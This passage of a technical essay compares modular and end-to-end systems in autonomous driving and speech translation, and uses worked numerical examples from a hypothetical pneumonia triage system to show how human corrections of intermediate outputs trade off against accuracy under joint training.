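UniAD's labelled components turned out to be unnecessary for a low collision rate, even in open-loop tests. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes a planner that does not need such labels. Its collision rate three seconds ahead was 0.43%, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast.

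### Driving results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work often uses closed-loop simulation. *HiP-AD* (2025) compares two versions of the same system on a small set of simulated routes. In one version, perception finishes before planning starts. The other version runs them in parallel and has them update each other repeatedly, and it did significantly better. This suggests that passing information only from perception to planning can reduce performance, although the experiment didn't test the effect of training the components separately.

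Joint training doesn't remove every bottleneck. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that UniAD's planner compresses all its information about the scene into a single query. When the researchers had this planner choose its speed by scoring the options on several criteria, UniAD's driving score fell from 45.12 to 40.50. Replacing the planner with one that had separate queries for each criterion raised the score to 59.44. Engineers who had tested the scoring method only with the original planner would have rejected it, although it worked well once the planner could supply the information it needed.

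In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) report that their single-camera model completed more of its routes in the CARLA simulator than the leading systems they compared it with. Those systems also used learned networks to plan their driving, so the result doesn't show that end-to-end driving beats systems built from separately engineered components, which Mirzaie and Rosenhahn describe as the industry's conventional method.

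### What companies deploy

Ullrich and colleagues write that companies still predominantly deploy modular driving systems. They say designs that combine modules with end-to-end training are emerging at companies such as Tesla and Wayve. They cite sources for this but give no count of vehicles.

Waymo's school-bus recall report is consistent with a system that has distinct parts. But engineers can identify such parts in a jointly trained system too, so the report doesn't establish how Waymo trains them. Waymo's staff have published research on EMMA, a single model that outputs driving plans as text. Guan and colleagues list only offline tests for EMMA, and the research doesn't show what software Waymo's robotaxis use.

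The answer also depends on what counts as modular. Guan and colleagues treat UniAD as end-to-end because its developers trained it around the final plan. *Lao Siji* (2026) also lists UniAD among end-to-end planners, but as the modular one. One survey could therefore count a similar deployed design as modular and another as end-to-end. For an operator, the label matters less than whether the car would respond sensibly if someone corrected an intermediate result.

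### Transcribing speech before translating it

In speech translation, a cascade uses one component to transcribe the speech and another to translate the transcript, while a direct system translates the recording itself. The direct system can use the speaker's tone, which the transcript may not preserve. If the cascade's first component transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the second has no recording to check the number against.

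*MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2025 Simultaneous Speech Translation Translation task* (2025) explains that direct systems typically need many recordings paired with translations, which are scarce and expensive. A cascade can instead learn transcription from recordings with transcripts and translation from translated texts, both of which are much easier to find.

So far, this advantage seems to have outweighed the lost information. The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) runs shared evaluations in which teams submit systems for the same tasks. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) states that cascades performed best in the previous year's campaign, citing *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign* (2025). It also mentions strong results for cascades on the test suite introduced in *Hearing to Translate*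 (2025), which compares cascades and direct systems with language models that process speech themselves. The MLLP-VRAIN UPV team builds cascades, so it has a reason to emphasise these results, but they agree with the results it reports from earlier campaigns.

A direct system could still catch up with cascades if developers collected more translated recordings or generated them artificially. The team hopes that finding the best audio and text components for its cascade will help build a combined speech model later.

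### What a fair comparison would require

*Lao Siji* compares driving planners using the weights their developers released, and gives each one the camera arrangement and timing it was trained with. This is a sensible way to find out which available planner drives best, but it can't show which design is better, because the planners learned from different data.

Giving both systems the same data isn't always fair either, because a cascade trained only on recordings with translations loses one of its main advantages. Researchers could instead give the team building each system the same budget. In the triage example, one team might pay radiologists to mark the findings on 2,000 X-rays, while the other buys outcome records for 10,000 patients. This would show which approach gives better results for the money, but not whether the interface itself reduces accuracy. To learn that, researchers would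 have to keep the data and network size the same and change only the interface.

Computing power also matters. A larger network may do better simply because it is larger, and a car has little time to run it. Guan and colleagues recommend that researchers report computing budgets, training data, sensors and random seeds. They also recommend reporting the controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking, since a good controller can hide weaknesses in the planner.

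Standard comparisons also leave out human corrections. IWSLT's *Offline ST track* ranks systems by an automatic measure of translation quality, and people then evaluate each team's best submission. Neither step measures how much a translation improves when someone corrects "fifty" to "fifteen" in the transcript. That is reasonable for a service that translates live speech without supervision, but a court whose staff check every transcript would want to know how good the translation is after their corrections.

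### When corrections make up for lower accuracy

Suppose the triage system decides correctly for 880 of 1,000 patients and an end-to-end network for 900, a difference of two percentage points. Of the triage system's 120 wrong decisions, 80 result from a wrong mark and would become right if someone corrected the mark. The other 40 have different causes, such as fluid around the lung.

If people introduced no new mistakes, they would need to correct only 20 of those 80 cases (25%) to make the two systems equally accurate. If they corrected half, the triage system would be right for 920 patients.

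Clinicians will miss some wrong marks and change some that were right. Suppose that if they checked every patient's marks, they would put 64 of the 80 decisions right but make 9 correct decisions wrong, for a net gain of 55. If they check a randomly chosen share v of the patients instead, the expected gain is 55v. The two systems are then equal when

880 + 55v = 900, so v = 20 / 55 ≈ 36%

This comparison still favours the triage system, because clinicians could also override the end-to-end network. Suppose that checking all its decisions would correct 40 errors and introduce 18, for a net gain of 22. If clinicians check the same share of patients with either system, the two are equal when

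880 + 55v = 900 + 22v, so v = 20 / 33 ≈ 61%

| Patients checked | Triage system, marks corrected | End-to-end network, no overrides | End-to-end network, with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 880 | 900 | 900 |
| 36% | 900 | 900 | 908 |
| 61% | 913 | 900 | 913 |
| 100% | 935 | 900 | 922 |

If clinicians gained as much per patient by overriding the network as by correcting marks, the triage system would always stay 20 decisions behind. Its advantage depends on clinicians judging findings better than they judge the decision as a whole, and there is still little direct evidence that they do.

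The calculation also assumes that both kinds of check take equally long. If reviewing a final decision took half as long as checking a patient's marks, clinicians could review all the network's decisions in the time they need to check half the patients' marks. The network would then be right for 922 patients and the triage system for about 908. The triage system would match the network only once clinicians had checked the marks of about 76% of patients (42 / 55). Checking only the most uncertain marks could save much of that time.

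### How joint training affects corrections

Joint training can improve accuracy but make corrections less reliable, because it fits each component to the values that the others usually produce. Suppose developers train the triage reader and risk model together, and the reader learns to give clear consolidation a score of 0.5. The risk model compensates with a weight of 3.0 instead of 1.5. For a patient whose only finding is consolidation, the result is the same as before:

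logit p = −3 + 3.0 × 0.5 = −1.5, so p = 0.182

The system correctly sends the patient home. But if a radiologist agrees from the X-ray that there is consolidation and enters 1, the logit becomes −3 + 3.0 × 1 = 0 and the risk 0.5. The system now admits the patient, although the radiologist has only confirmed what the reader found. The score in this example contains information only about consolidation, so this can happen even without leakage. The developers could prevent it by converting "present" to 0.5 before it reaches the risk model, or by training the risk model on the values that people will enter.

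In other systems, a correction may have too little effect. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which UniAD planned a reasonable path even though its tracking component failed to detect objects. The planner also uses the camera-based representation of the scene, so it can make up for some tracking errors. But this also means that if an operator deletes a falsely detected vehicle, the planner may still avoid it. Moving a vehicle's box on the screen might not work either, because later components also use the vehicle's query, and nobody knows which numbers in the query to change.

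UniAD's occupancy forecast is easier to control. The planner adjusts its path with a fixed formula that penalises paths close to occupied areas, so if an operator marked an area near the path as occupied, the path would move away from it. In Hu and colleagues' tests, this adjustment reduced the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05%, although the path was slightly further from the human driver's.

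Guan and colleagues suggest that developers decide which interfaces must stay stable for safety and debugging, and train the rest of the system around them. Without a stable interface, even a better component can cause problems. If the hospital bought a new reader that gave clear consolidation a score of 0.9, the jointly trained risk model would raise the estimate for a patient with only consolidation from 0.182 to 0.426. The hospital would have to retrain or adjust the risk model before using the new reader, and then check again that a radiologist's corrections improve the system's decisions.
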